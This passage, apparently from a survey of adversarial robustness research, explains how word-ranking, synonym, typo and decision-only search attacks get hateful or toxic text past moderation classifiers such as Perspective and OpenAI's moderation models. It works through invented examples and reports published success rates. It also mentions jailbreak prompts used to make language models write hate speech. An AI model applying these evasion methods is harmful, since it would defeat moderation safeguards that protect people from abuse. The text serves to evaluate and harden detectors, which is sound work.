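Two attacks that both have access to the classifier's weights can have very different success rates. When Hou and colleagues attacked a RoBERTa film-review classifier, HotFlip succeeded on 23.3% of texts and TextGrad on 96.5%. A defence can also make the gradient a poor guide to which edits will work without removing those edits. In the same study, GBDA succeeded on only 27.7% of texts against a BERT model hardened with a defence called ASCC, down from 85.7% on the ordinary model. That result alone would make the defence look effective, but TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients,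 succeeded on 83.5% of texts against the hardened model, and TextGrad on 92.0%.

Bespalov and colleagues found a similar gap on toxicity detectors. They attacked a classifier of offensive tweets with the same edits and constraints each time, changing only the search. Ranking the words by gradient succeeded 67.6% of the time, ranking them by masking each word in turn 72.2%, and a beam search that used only the detector's scores 90.1%. On a binary detector trained on Jigsaw comments, all three methods exceeded 98%, and gradient ranking averaged 27 queries, compared with 48 for masking. In these tests, using gradients sometimes saved queries but never produced more adversarial examples.

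*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports a 70% white-box success rate against a classifier of harmful text as a lower bound, because its attack ran for only 50 steps. An evaluator can tighten the lower bound by running several attacks and counting a seed text as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. If a gradient attack breaks 130 of 200 seed texts, a score-based attack breaks 140, and 110 are common to both, at least 160 (80%) are vulnerable.

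### Certified bounds

An upper bound requires a proof that no allowed edit works. For the invented detector, the weights already showed that no single replacement gets the seed text past it. No single deletion or insertion does either, because deleting a word has the same effect as giving it a weight of 0, and inserting one can't lower z. The proof therefore covers every one-word edit, including those that no search has tried.

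Deep networks are too complicated for such a simple argument, so researchers often certify a modified classifier instead. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, make many copies of a text, delete each word of each copy at random with probability p, and let the classifier vote on what is left. The majority label becomes the verdict. An attacker who changes r words can affect only the copies in which at least one changed word survives, and their share is 1 − p^r. If a share μ of the copies votes "toxic", a detector with two labels is certain to keep its verdict as long as:

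1 − p^r ≤ μ − 0.5

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the limit is 45% of the votes. Changing five words can affect 41% and changing six can affect 47%, so the certified radius, meaning the number of edits the guarantee covers, is five. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for inserted and deleted words. A misspelled word counts as one edit. Because they estimate μ from a few thousand random copies, each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

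A certificate that covers only substitutions no longer applies once an attacker inserts a word. *Text-CRS* (2023) offers certificates for several kinds of edit, but only for one kind at a time. Huang and colleagues calculate that these certificates cover nothing for texts longer than two words when converted to a guarantee against any mixture of edits.

The median certified radius in *CERT-ED* was two words for news topics and film reviews, and six to eight for spam and unreliable news. None of its five datasets concerns toxicity. Research on the method continues; *AdaptDel* (2025), for example, makes the deletion rate adaptable. But for the toxicity detectors discussed above, attacks give only the lower end of the range, and no certificate sets the upper end.

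Random deletion may also suit toxicity detection poorly, because a comment's toxicity often depends on one or two words. At a 90% deletion rate, at least one insult in "You are a stupid idiot" survives in only 19% of the copies, so the modified version of the invented detector would let the original text through. At a 50% rate, 75% of the copies would still be flagged, but one changed word could affect half of the votes, twice the 25 points that the formula allows. The certificate would therefore cover no edits, even though no one-word edit gets this text past the unmodified detector.

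## Attacks that use the detector's scores

An attacker who can read a detector's scores but not its weights can run a greedy search with word importance ranking. DeepWordBug, TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger and ToxicTrap all work this way but differ in how they rank words and what they replace them with. These attacks need only a numerical score, so researchers have run them against commercial services as well as open-weight models.

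### Ranking the words, then editing them

The first stage gives each word an importance score. If F is the toxicity score and x is the seed text:

importance of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Some attacks instead mask the word, replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word so that the other words keep their positions. In the second stage, the attack edits the words in order of importance until the detector no longer flags the text as toxic.

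Suppose an attacker tries this on the invented detector, using a small thesaurus that lists "fool" and "dunce" for "idiot", and "silly" and "foolish" for "stupid". The threshold is 0.5.

| Query | Text submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are a stupid idiot | 0.89 |
| 2 to 4 | the same, without "You", "are" or "a" | 0.89 each time |
| 5 | the same, without "stupid" | 0.65 |
| 6 | the same, without "idiot" | 0.52 |
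| 7 | You are a stupid fool | 0.60 |
| 8 | You are a stupid dunce | 0.52 |
| 9 | You are a silly dunce | 0.27 |
| 10 | You are a foolish dunce | 0.20 |

Deleting "idiot" lowers the toxicity score more than deleting "stupid", so the attack replaces "idiot" first. It chooses "dunce" as the replacement because "dunce" lowers the score more than "fool" does. After that change, replacing "stupid" with either of its two candidate substitutes gets the text past the detector.

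For a text of n words, an attack that edits k of them and tries m substitutes for each one needs:

queries = 1 + n + k × m

In the example, that is 1 + 5 + 2 × 2 = 10 queries. Doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the number of queries.

The shortcut can fail when a text contains two insults and either one is enough for a flag. For example, with the version of the invented detector that uses only the largest word weight, deleting either "idiot" from "You idiot, you complete idiot" doesn't change the score, because the other one remains. Both words therefore get an importance of zero. Replacing only one doesn't lower the score either, so a greedy search that keeps only edits that help would discard each replacement and stop, although making both together would work.

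### Other ways to rank the words

DeepWordBug comes with four scoring functions. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, designed them mainly for recurrent networks, which read a text in order. The functions are:

- replace-1: the fall in the score when an unknown word takes the word's place
- temporal head: the score of the text up to and including the word, minus the score of the text before it
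- temporal tail: the score of the text from the word onwards, minus the score of the text after it
- combined: the head score plus λ times the tail score, where the attacker chooses λ

On "You are a stupid idiot", with λ = 1, the invented detector gives these values:

| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.245 | 0.572 |
| idiot | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.448 | 0.814 |

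All four put "idiot" first, but the choice among them made a large difference on real classifiers. Gao and colleagues attacked two networks on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions, encyclopedia entries and spam, with up to 30 character edits per text. The table gives the average fall in accuracy as a share of the accuracy before the attack.

| Ranking | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
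|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 11% |
| Gradient | 16% | 22% |
| Replace-1 | 63% | 49% |
| Temporal head | 44% | 11% |
| Temporal tail | 68% | 32% |
| Combined | 64% | 30% |

The tail score was best against the LSTM, but only the replace-1 score worked well against both the LSTM and the CNN. The head score did no better than chance against the CNN. Later attacks mostly rank words by deletion or masking. Bespalov and colleagues' adaptation of DeepWordBug for toxicity detectors also ranked words by deletion.

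PWWS, short for probability-weighted word saliency, ranks words by multiplying two numbers. The first is the word's saliency, which is the change in the score when a placeholder replaces the word, rescaled so that the values for all the words add up to 1. The second is the largest fall in the score that replacing the word with a synonym can produce. A strongly toxic word with no helpful synonym therefore ranks lower than it would by saliency alone.

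PWWS uses many queries because it tests every synonym of every word before it makes its first edit. For a 20-word comment with 20 synonyms per word, that takes about 420 queries. An attack that ranks words by deletion and then edits three of them takes about 80.

TextBugger ranks sentences first to save queries on longer texts. In the score-based version, Li and colleagues submit each sentence separately and discard any that the detector doesn't flag. They then go through the remaining sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and rank the words in each by how much the score drops when a word is deleted. If a comment has ten sentences of ten words each and the detector flags only one, the ranking takes about 20 queries instead of 100.

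This shortcut fails when toxicity builds up across sentences. The invented detector gives "You silly fool. You silly, silly fool." a score of 0.60 but classifies each sentence as non-toxic on its own. TextBugger would discard both sentences and have nothing left to edit.

### Choosing the edits

After ranking the words, DeepWordBug misspells them by swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a random letter, deleting one or inserting one. Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit mattered little against a word-level network, because nearly every misspelling became the same "unknown" word. Swaps did slightly worse only because each counts as two edits.

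As published, DeepWordBug makes no further queries after the ranking, so it doesn't test its edits. It keeps editing until it reaches its edit limit, even if the text would already have passed the detector. In an average spam email of 190 words, 30 one-letter edits changed 16% of the words. The news stories averaged only 41 words, so the same number of edits could change nearly three quarters of the words in a story. An edit limit is therefore a poor guide to how readable the result is unless the tester also reports the perturbation rate.

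TextFooler uses synonyms and has much stricter rules. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, objected that misspellings look unnatural, and wanted texts that people would read as normal and classify as before. The attack works as follows:

1. Rank the words by deletion, then drop function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the next word on the list, collect up to 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
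3. Remove candidates with a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and reject it if the new sentence encoding is too far from the old one.
5. If any candidate gets past the classifier, choose the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and return to step 2.

The choice of embedding matters because ordinary embeddings place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, as opposites often do. Li and colleagues found "better" among the nearest neighbours of "worst" in one popular embedding. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which their developers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

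In step 5, TextFooler chooses among the passing candidates by similarity, not by score. On the invented detector, "silly dunce" and "foolish dunce" both pass, and TextFooler would take whichever has the encoding more similar to the original's, even if it scores higher. Its successful attacks can therefore score just below the threshold, and lowering the threshold slightly would catch them.

The published algorithm's description compares each candidate text with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the partly edited version. With the pseudocode's method, a series of small changes could each pass the check while the text drifts far from its original meaning. Implementations also differ in their settings. The TextFooler recipe that Bespalov and colleagues adapted accepts word similarities above 0.5 instead of 0.7. A tester should report these settings, since the attack's name doesn't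 specify them.

Jin and colleagues' results for BERT show how the number of queries grows with text length, although they did not test toxicity detectors. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before and after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0%, 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News stories | 43 | 94.2%, 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
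| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0%, 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Full film reviews | 215 | 90.9%, 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8%, 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. PWWS does not check how similar the new sentence is to the original. WordNet lists a word's different senses, so a substitute may fit the wrong one. In an example from Bespalov and colleagues, a WordNet substitution turned "white trash" into "ashen trash".

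TextBugger chooses from the same five edits, a mixture of typos and synonyms, as its white-box version. Testing them all takes up to five queries per word, but TextBugger should need fewer edits than DeepWordBug, which chooses at random. The attack fails if the similarity between the original and edited texts falls below 0.8.

### Detectors with several labels

Many toxicity detectors give a text several labels at once. One of the models that Bespalov and colleagues attacked with ToxicTrap has six: benign, obscene, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit. An attack on such a model needs a single number to guide the search. ToxicTrap adds them up as follows:

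goal value = benign score + sum over the toxic labels of (1 − score)

Suppose a comment scores 0.1 for benign, 0.9 for insult, 0.7 for obscene and 0.1 for each of the other three toxic labels. Its goal value is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 2.7 = 3.2. An edit that lowers the insult score to 0.2 and raises the benign score to 0.3 increases the goal value to 4.1, so the search keeps it. But the attack succeeds only when the benign score is above 0.5 and every toxic score is below 0.5, and here the benign score is still 0.3 and the obscene score is still 0.7.

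The attack's goal is simpler when the detector gives each text a single label. For a detector with three classes (benign, offensive and hateful), ToxicTrap's goal is to raise the score for "benign".

The table compares several searches on the six-label model, which Bespalov and colleagues trained on Jigsaw comments, and on a three-class model trained on tweets. All the searches use the same mixture of synonyms and character edits. "Weighted saliency" is a ranking like the one in PWWS. Genetic search keeps a population of edited texts and combines them.

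| Search | Six labels: ASR | Queries | Three classes: ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, deletion | 98.6% | 50 | 71.5% | 48 |
| Greedy, masking | 98.8% | 49 | 72.2% | 48 |
| Greedy, weighted saliency | 98.5% | 420 | 74.7% | 179 |
| Genetic | 88.9% | 877 | 80.5% | 1,026 |
| Beam | 99.5% | 756 | 90.1% | 442 |

Attacks on the six-label model had to turn off every toxic label, but this requirement hardly protected the detector. The same masking attack succeeded 99.3% of the time on a two-label model trained on the same comments. Weighted saliency used more than eight times as many queries as masking and was no more successful.

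The tweet model was harder to fool, perhaps because its texts were shorter and its network was larger and had been trained on abusive language, rather than because of the number of classes. The successful edits also changed 19% of the words on average, which seems inconsistent with the recipe's 10% limit. Beam search succeeded more often than masking on this model but used about nine times as many queries. If a greedy attack fails on a quarter of the seed texts, a tester should therefore try a beam search on those texts before concluding that the detector is robust on them.

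Bespalov and colleagues also varied the number of substitutes per word, without character edits. The attack on the tweet model succeeded 33.7% of the time with five neighbours from the embedding, 66.7% with 20, and 70.0% with 50, while the number of queries rose from 22 to 41 to 81. Adding character edits to the 20 neighbours raised the success rate more than adding another 30 neighbours did, and required only about seven extra queries.

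### Commercial services in 2018

Li and colleagues were early to run a search program against commercial toxicity services. They used comments from the same Kaggle dataset as in their white-box tests, and let DeepWordBug change at most 10% of the words.

| Detector | DeepWordBug ASR | TextBugger ASR | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
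| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

Only Perspective, ParallelDots and Aylien were ready-made detectors; Li and colleagues trained the IBM and Facebook models themselves on 80% of the Kaggle data. ParallelDots and Aylien labelled only 72% and 75% of the unaltered comments correctly, compared with 99% for Perspective. As in the white-box tests, a change of label in either direction counted as a success.

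TextBugger is better known for its 100% success rate against Amazon and Microsoft services that classify film reviews as positive or negative, but that rate doesn't apply to toxicity detection.

TextBugger averaged 103 seconds per comment on Perspective, and DeepWordBug averaged 400 seconds. Against all five toxicity detectors, TextBugger chose look-alike characters most often and synonyms least often. It had only five synonyms to choose from for each word, and many classifiers of the time couldn't recognize misspelled words.

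### HateBench: five attacks on three detectors

Shen and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of these attacks on widely used hate speech detectors. They asked six language models to write positive and negative statements about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreak prompts (instructions designed to get around a model's safety training). Annotators labelled 3,641 of the outputs as hate speech.

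The attacks targeted three detectors: OpenAI's text-moderation; TweetHate, which had the best overall accuracy of eight detectors in an earlier part of the study; and Perspective, chosen because so many people used it. The attacker could see each detector's label and score. The attacks used a random sample of 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had flagged, but for text-moderation, the threshold for selecting texts was lower than the one the attacks had to beat.

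Becker and colleagues found the thresholds in the study's code: 0.356 for Perspective, 0.37 for text-moderation and 0.5 for TweetHate. An attack on Perspective therefore had to push the score well below the 0.5 that many users would choose.

Four of the attacks rank words and then edit them. The fifth, Paraphrase, prompts a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, to rewrite the whole text while keeping its meaning. Paraphrase has no perturbation rate because it doesn't edit word by word.

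| Detector | Attack | ASR | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 13.9% | 126 |
| | TextBugger | 84.9% | 18.1% | 194 |
| | PWWS | 93.3% | 12.2% | 504 |
| | TextFooler | 96.6% | 11.9% | 329 |
| | Paraphrase | 82.4% | n/a | 19 |
| text-moderation | DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 12.5% | 100 |
| | TextBugger | 83.3% | 23.6% | 137 |
| | PWWS | 90.3% | 10.5% | 456 |
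| | TextFooler | 97.4% | 11.0% | 222 |
| | Paraphrase | 93.9% | n/a | 11 |
| TweetHate | DeepWordBug | 75.8% | 12.9% | 82 |
| | TextBugger | 78.3% | 17.9% | 131 |
| | PWWS | 88.3% | 10.2% | 457 |
| | TextFooler | 97.5% | 11.5% | 207 |
| | Paraphrase | 83.3% | n/a | 17 |

TextFooler had the highest success rate on every detector and, on Perspective, changed the smallest share of words. Even DeepWordBug got about three quarters of the texts past detection. Paraphrase needed very few queries, but its rewrites were often no longer hateful towards the same group.

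With about 120 seed texts, each text accounts for nearly one percentage point of the success rate, so small differences between attacks mean little. The larger differences appeared again when Becker and colleagues repeated the attacks on the same texts, on a new random sample from HateBench, and on hate speech that they regenerated with a partly different set of models. They used omni-moderation in place of text-moderation.

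| Detector | Seed texts | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | same | 77.3% | 86.6% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| | new sample | 71.7% | 76.7% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| | regenerated | 79.2% | 89.2% | 81.7% | 91.7% |
| omni-moderation | same | 71.1% | 77.2% | 86.0% | 99.1% |
| | new sample | 66.7% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| | regenerated | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 96.5% |
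| TweetHate | same | 76.7% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| | new sample | 66.7% | 69.4% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| | regenerated | 68.1% | 65.5% | 88.2% | 97.5% |

TextFooler beat DeepWordBug in all nine comparisons, by 12 to 32 points. PWWS was less consistent. Against Perspective on the regenerated texts, it did worse than TextBugger and only slightly better than DeepWordBug, so the advantage of word substitution depends on how the attack finds its substitutes.

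These success rates are based on a single hate probability from each detector. A site that acts on OpenAI's overall flag, for example, would also block a text that still counted as harassment. To test such a site, an evaluator would need a goal function like ToxicTrap's.

### Why word substitution beat typos

One likely reason is that TextFooler can try up to 50 substitutes for a word, while DeepWordBug has four kinds of typo. In ToxicTrap's results, raising the number of candidates from five neighbours to 20 nearly doubled the success rate on tweets.

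Typos may also work less well on these detectors than on the dictionary-based models of 2018. TweetHate is based on RoBERTa, which reads subword tokens, and in 2022 Google researchers described a new generation of Perspective built on networks that read individual characters. Such models may still recognise parts of a misspelled word, whereas a synonym replaces the whole word. Nobody has isolated this effect, though. The change in DeepWordBug's success rate on Perspective, from 33.5% in 2018 to 78.2% in HateBench, doesn't measure it because the two studies used different texts, edit limits and definitions of success.

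Word substitution can also succeed by removing the group that the text was about, which is less useful to a real attacker. Shen and colleagues masked words one at a time and found that names of identity groups were among the words that affected the detectors most, alongside words such as "inferior", "burden" and "weak". An attack that replaces words in order of importance will therefore target identity words early.

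When TextFooler was restricted so that it could not change those words, its success rate on Perspective fell from 96.6% to 85.2%. The restricted version's success rate was 95.5% on text-moderation and 95.2% on TweetHate, only about two points lower than without the restriction. The reproduction found a larger effect. The table gives TextFooler's lead over DeepWordBug in percentage points, calculated from the success rates that Becker and colleagues report.

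| Detector | Seed texts | Unrestricted lead | Restricted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | same | 19.3 | 8.4 |
| | new sample | 16.6 | 5.0 |
| | regenerated | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| omni-moderation | same | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| | new sample | 25.0 | 16.6 |
| | regenerated | 20.4 | 11.5 |
| TweetHate | same | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| | new sample | 32.4 | 26.1 |
| | regenerated | 29.4 | 25.2 |

Preventing TextFooler from changing identity words removes more than half of its lead over DeepWordBug on Perspective, but leaves most of it on TweetHate. The comparison is slightly unfair to TextFooler, because DeepWordBug could still misspell those words. But an evaluator who wants to know whether synonyms are a bigger threat than typos to a particular detector should use the restricted version, because some of the unrestricted version's successes are texts that no longer attack anyone in particular.

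### What the extra successes cost

In HateBench, TextFooler needed 2.2 to 2.6 times as many queries as DeepWordBug, and PWWS needed 4 to 5.6 times as many. Shen and colleagues write that attacks use most of their queries to find the important words. That fits PWWS, which tests all the synonyms while it ranks the words, but it doesn't seem to fit TextFooler. Ranking the words in a 66-word text, the average length in HateBench, takes about 66 queries, a fifth of the 329 that TextFooler used on Perspective. TextFooler must have used most of the rest to test substitutes. If it changed 12% of the words, or about eight per text, it tried roughly 33 substitutes for each.

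A faster ranking method would therefore speed up TextFooler only slightly. Trying fewer substitutes would help more, and ToxicTrap's results suggest that cutting the list from 50 to 20 lowers the success rate by only a few points.

An evaluator can also combine attacks, by running DeepWordBug on every seed text and TextFooler only on those that DeepWordBug fails to get through. The combined success rate can't be lower than TextFooler's own, because TextFooler still gets a try at every text that DeepWordBug didn't break. On Perspective, DeepWordBug left 21.8% of the texts, so the average cost would be:

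126 + 0.218 × 329 ≈ 198 queries

The leftover texts are probably harder than average. Even if TextFooler needed twice as many queries for them, the average would be about 270, still fewer than if TextFooler were run on every text.

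## Attacks that see only the decision

An attacker who sees only the detector's verdict can't rank words the way DeepWordBug and TextFooler do. Deleting either insult from "You are a stupid idiot" lowers the invented detector's score but leaves it above the threshold, so the verdict is still "flagged", as it is after deleting "you", "are" or "a". After five queries, the attacker hasn't learned which words matter. Trying synonyms one at a time doesn't help either, because this text needs two swaps.

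Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give this in *LimeAttack* as the reason score-based attacks can't calculate word importance from labels alone. Someone posting on a platform usually sees at most the classifier's decision, so researchers have looked for other ways to find the words that matter.

### Starting from a text that passes

Single-word tests become informative once the attacker has a version of the text that the detector doesn't flag. Restoring one original word may then bring the flag back, which shows that the word matters. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds an attack on this observation, and most decision-only attacks use it in some form. These attacks replace words at random until the flag disappears, restore as many of the originals as they can, and then look for better synonyms for the words that have to stay changed.

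The table shows this on the invented detector, with the seed text "Only a stupid idiot parks there".

| Query | Text submitted | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a stupid idiot stops there | flagged | replace another word |
| 2 | Only a stupid fool stops there | flagged | replace another word |
| 3 | Only a silly fool stops there | passes | start restoring |
| 4 | Only a silly fool parks there | passes | keep "parks" |
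| 5 | Only a stupid fool parks there | flagged | return to "silly" |
| 6 | Only a silly idiot parks there | flagged | return to "fool" |
| 7 | Only a silly dunce parks there | passes | keep "dunce" if it is closer in meaning |

The attacker can compare meanings with a sentence encoder on their own computer, so that part costs no queries.

A random start can succeed where a greedy score-based search fails. One example is "You idiot, you complete idiot" against the version of the invented detector that uses only the largest word weight. The random start keeps replacing words whether or not each replacement lowers the score, and the text passes once it has replaced both insults.

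### The genetic algorithm

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) set the pattern for later attacks. Its attack starts by randomly replacing up to 30% of the words. Each replacement comes from the original word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding that TextFooler also uses, and must have the same part of speech as the original.

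To restore words, the attack first puts each original word back on its own and tests whether the text still fools the classifier. It then restores the words that passed this test one after another, starting with the one that brings the text closest in meaning to the original, and stops when the next restoration would bring back the correct label.

A genetic algorithm then improves the result. It keeps a population of about 30 altered texts, all of which fool the classifier, and favours those most similar to the original. A mutation tries to put one original word back, and if that fails it tries the word's other synonyms. A crossover mixes two altered texts word by word. The algorithm runs for up to 100 rounds.

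Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers and measured how much each stage of the attack reduces the share of words changed. IMDB contains long film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and SNLI contains short sentence pairs for which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
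| Random start and restoring | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Random start and genetic algorithm | 4.2% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The full attack did slightly better than TextFooler despite having less information. On Yelp reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 96.5% to 5.2% and changed 6.4% of the words, less than half the share TextFooler changed. However, Maheshwary and colleagues don't state a query budget. They also filtered out adversarial examples with more than 25% of words changed, and don't say whether they counted these as failures.

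Mutating one position can take up to 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each of 50 synonyms. If 15 words of a Yelp review still differ from the original after restoring, creating the first population could take 765 queries.

### Getting more from each query

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changed both how original words are restored and how synonyms are chosen. After restoring each word, it recalculates which one is best to restore next, since each restoration changes how similar the text is to the original. To improve a remaining substitute, it tests five random synonyms on the classifier and keeps the most similar one that still fools it. It then compares five neighbours of that synonym using only the sentence encoder, works out which direction in the embedding improves the similarity, and looks for a substitute in that direction.

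Most of the reduction in changed words comes from restoring original words. In tests on a convolutional network with a budget of 1,000 queries, the random start changed 39.2% of the words in short film reviews. HQA-Attack reduced this to 11.2%, while a version that restored words and then picked synonyms at random reduced it to 11.7%. For Yelp reviews, the three figures were 38.6%, 6.3% and 7.9%.

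Restoring the original words can still use up a small query budget. If the random start changed k words, HQA-Attack needs at least k queries to restore them all, and up to k(k + 1)/2 if it keeps trying words that it can't restore. For a review with 50 changed words, that means between 50 and 1,275 queries.

TextHacker learns from its earlier queries by keeping a table of weights for words and positions, which it updates after each change according to whether the correct label came back. It then concentrates on restoring the original words at positions that seem unimportant. On IMDB reviews, removing the table raised the share of words altered from 3.4% to 6.2%, while the success rate barely changed.

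Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, go further by predicting which candidates deserve a query at all. (This is a different team from the one that developed GBDA.) LBA starts in the usual way, then repeatedly picks one of the changed positions and proposes a random synonym for it. It gives the resulting text a value:

value = A × Q

A is higher for positions that have often been among the changed words when earlier texts fooled the classifier. LBA puts these counts through an exponential, so a position with two more such texts gets about seven times the weight. Q measures the quality of the text:

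Q = 0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × reduction in words changed + 0.15 × grammar + 0.10 × fluency

(As printed, the fluency term increases as the text becomes less fluent, which is presumably a slip that anyone reimplementing the attack should fix.)

LBA computes the ratio of the candidate's value to the current text's, corrected for how similar each is to the original. The higher the ratio, the more likely LBA is to accept the candidate. It sends only accepted candidates to the classifier, so rejected ones use no queries. The method adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly.

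Because the choice is partly random, LBA sometimes accepts a text that looks worse, and it can move on from a text that the classifier labels correctly. It can also return to a position it has already changed. A greedy search that settles each word before going on to the next can't reach some of the combinations that LBA can.

### Starting from the original text

A random start changes many words that the attack must later restore. LimeAttack avoids this by starting from the original text. It makes as many masked copies as the text has words, masking several words in each, and records the label of each copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the label from which words are present. The model's coefficients rank the words, which single deletions couldn't do. Finally, LimeAttack runs a beam search over synonyms.

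Masking several words at once also works on the invented detector. "You are a stupid idiot" passes only if both insults are masked. If each word has a 50% chance of being masked, a quarter of the copies pass, and the attacker can tell from those copies which words matter.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for a "pivot set", a small group of words that holds the label in place. For a candidate set S, the attack keeps the words in S, masks others at random, and estimates:

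p(S) = share of masked copies that keep the original label

On the invented detector, keeping "idiot" and masking each other word with 50% probability gives p = 1, because the weight of "idiot", 2.0, is enough for a flag by itself. Keeping "stupid" instead also gives p = 1. Keeping "you" gives p = 0.75, because the detector doesn't flag the text when both insults are masked.

A few copies aren't enough to tell these words apart reliably. In 24% of trials with five copies, "you" would keep the flag in all five and look as important as an insult. PivotAttack therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. Each option is a candidate set of words, and a query succeeds if the label stays the same. The algorithm spends more queries on the candidates that are hardest to separate. It starts with single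 words and adds another word if no set reaches p = 0.85.

PivotAttack then replaces the pivot words with synonyms. This doesn't always change the label, even though keeping the pivot words is enough to preserve it. If PivotAttack chose "idiot" as the pivot set and replaced it, "stupid" elsewhere in the text would still trigger the flag. The attack would have to continue through its ranking of the other words, where "stupid" should come next.

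The bandit algorithm's statistical guarantee is very weak at the published settings, which require only 15% confidence that a pivot set meets the 0.85 threshold. Stricter settings would need more queries, and the bandit stage can already use up to 80 of the 100 queries in the budget.

Finding pivot words also helped only modestly. Against an LSTM classifier, choosing the pivot set at random lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews. PivotAttack can relax its limit on changed words while it has queries left. Fixing that limit at 10% also lowered its success rates, to 14.4% and 47.2%, slightly below the best competing attack on each dataset (14.5% for TextHacker and 48.3% for LimeAttack).

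### Why random synonyms beat TextFooler at 50 queries

With small budgets, decision-only attacks can have much higher success rates than attacks that see scores. The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for a BERT classifier on short film reviews, with the success rate followed by the share of words changed. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both decision-only, use the word embedding to estimate which changes will bring the text closer to the original.

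| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (scores) | 13.7%, 11.4% | 51.9%, 13.9% | 73.2%, 14.9% |
| TextBugger (scores) | 32.6%, 10.2% | 58.9%, 12.1% | 63.3%, 13.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 90.7%, 31.0% | 93.6%, 27.2% | 94.6%, 24.1% |
| TextHoaxer | 90.7%, 21.6% | 93.6%, 16.9% | 94.6%, 15.8% |
| LeapAttack | 90.7%, 23.6% | 93.6%, 17.0% | 94.6%, 14.7% |
| HQA-Attack | 90.7%, 25.2% | 93.6%, 16.2% | 94.6%, 14.4% |
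| LBA | 90.7%, 14.0% | 93.6%, 12.4% | 94.6%, 12.1% |

All five decision-only attacks have the same success rate, 90.7%, because they share the same random start. An attack succeeds once that start fools the classifier, and the later steps only improve the text. The success rate therefore measures how often random synonym replacement works, so it can't be used to compare LBA with the 2020 genetic algorithm. LBA is better by the share of words changed.

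TextFooler does badly because it runs out of queries. The reviews average 20 words, so scoring the original and ranking the words takes about 21 of the 50 queries. The remaining 29 may not be enough to test even one word's substitutes, since TextFooler considers up to 50 substitutes for each word. A random start could replace every word in the review using 20 queries.

The attacks also follow different rules, since TextFooler checks the sentence encoding and the random start doesn't. The random start may have succeeded on some of the texts TextFooler failed on by using changes TextFooler wouldn't allow. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding the scores makes a classifier easier to attack. An attacker who can see the scores can also ignore them and use a random start.

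Many of the altered reviews no longer expressed the original opinion clearly. With the 100-query budget, volunteers correctly labeled 62.8% of the genetic algorithm's examples and 70.4% of LBA's. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the reviews, and it correctly labeled 91.5% of the originals but no more than 66.2% of any attack's altered versions at 50 queries. Unless the edits also fooled GPT-4o, at least a quarter of the "successes" no longer clearly conveyed the original sentiment.

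In these tests, LBA had the best balance of high success rate and few changed words, and its advantage was larger on longer texts. On Yelp reviews with 200 queries, it changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 17.2% for TextHoaxer, the next best decision-only attack. TextFooler changed 7.7% but succeeded on only 32.2% of the reviews, while the decision-only attacks succeeded on 97.1%.

### How one attack can score 97% and 6%

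LeapAttack succeeds on 97.1% of Yelp reviews in the LBA paper and on 6.1% in the PivotAttack paper, against a BERT classifier in both. The query budgets, 200 and 100, differ too little to explain the gap. The table adds LeapAttack's results from other papers and on MR, a dataset of short movie reviews, all against BERT.

| Data | Tests | Queries | Limit on words changed | ASR | Words changed |
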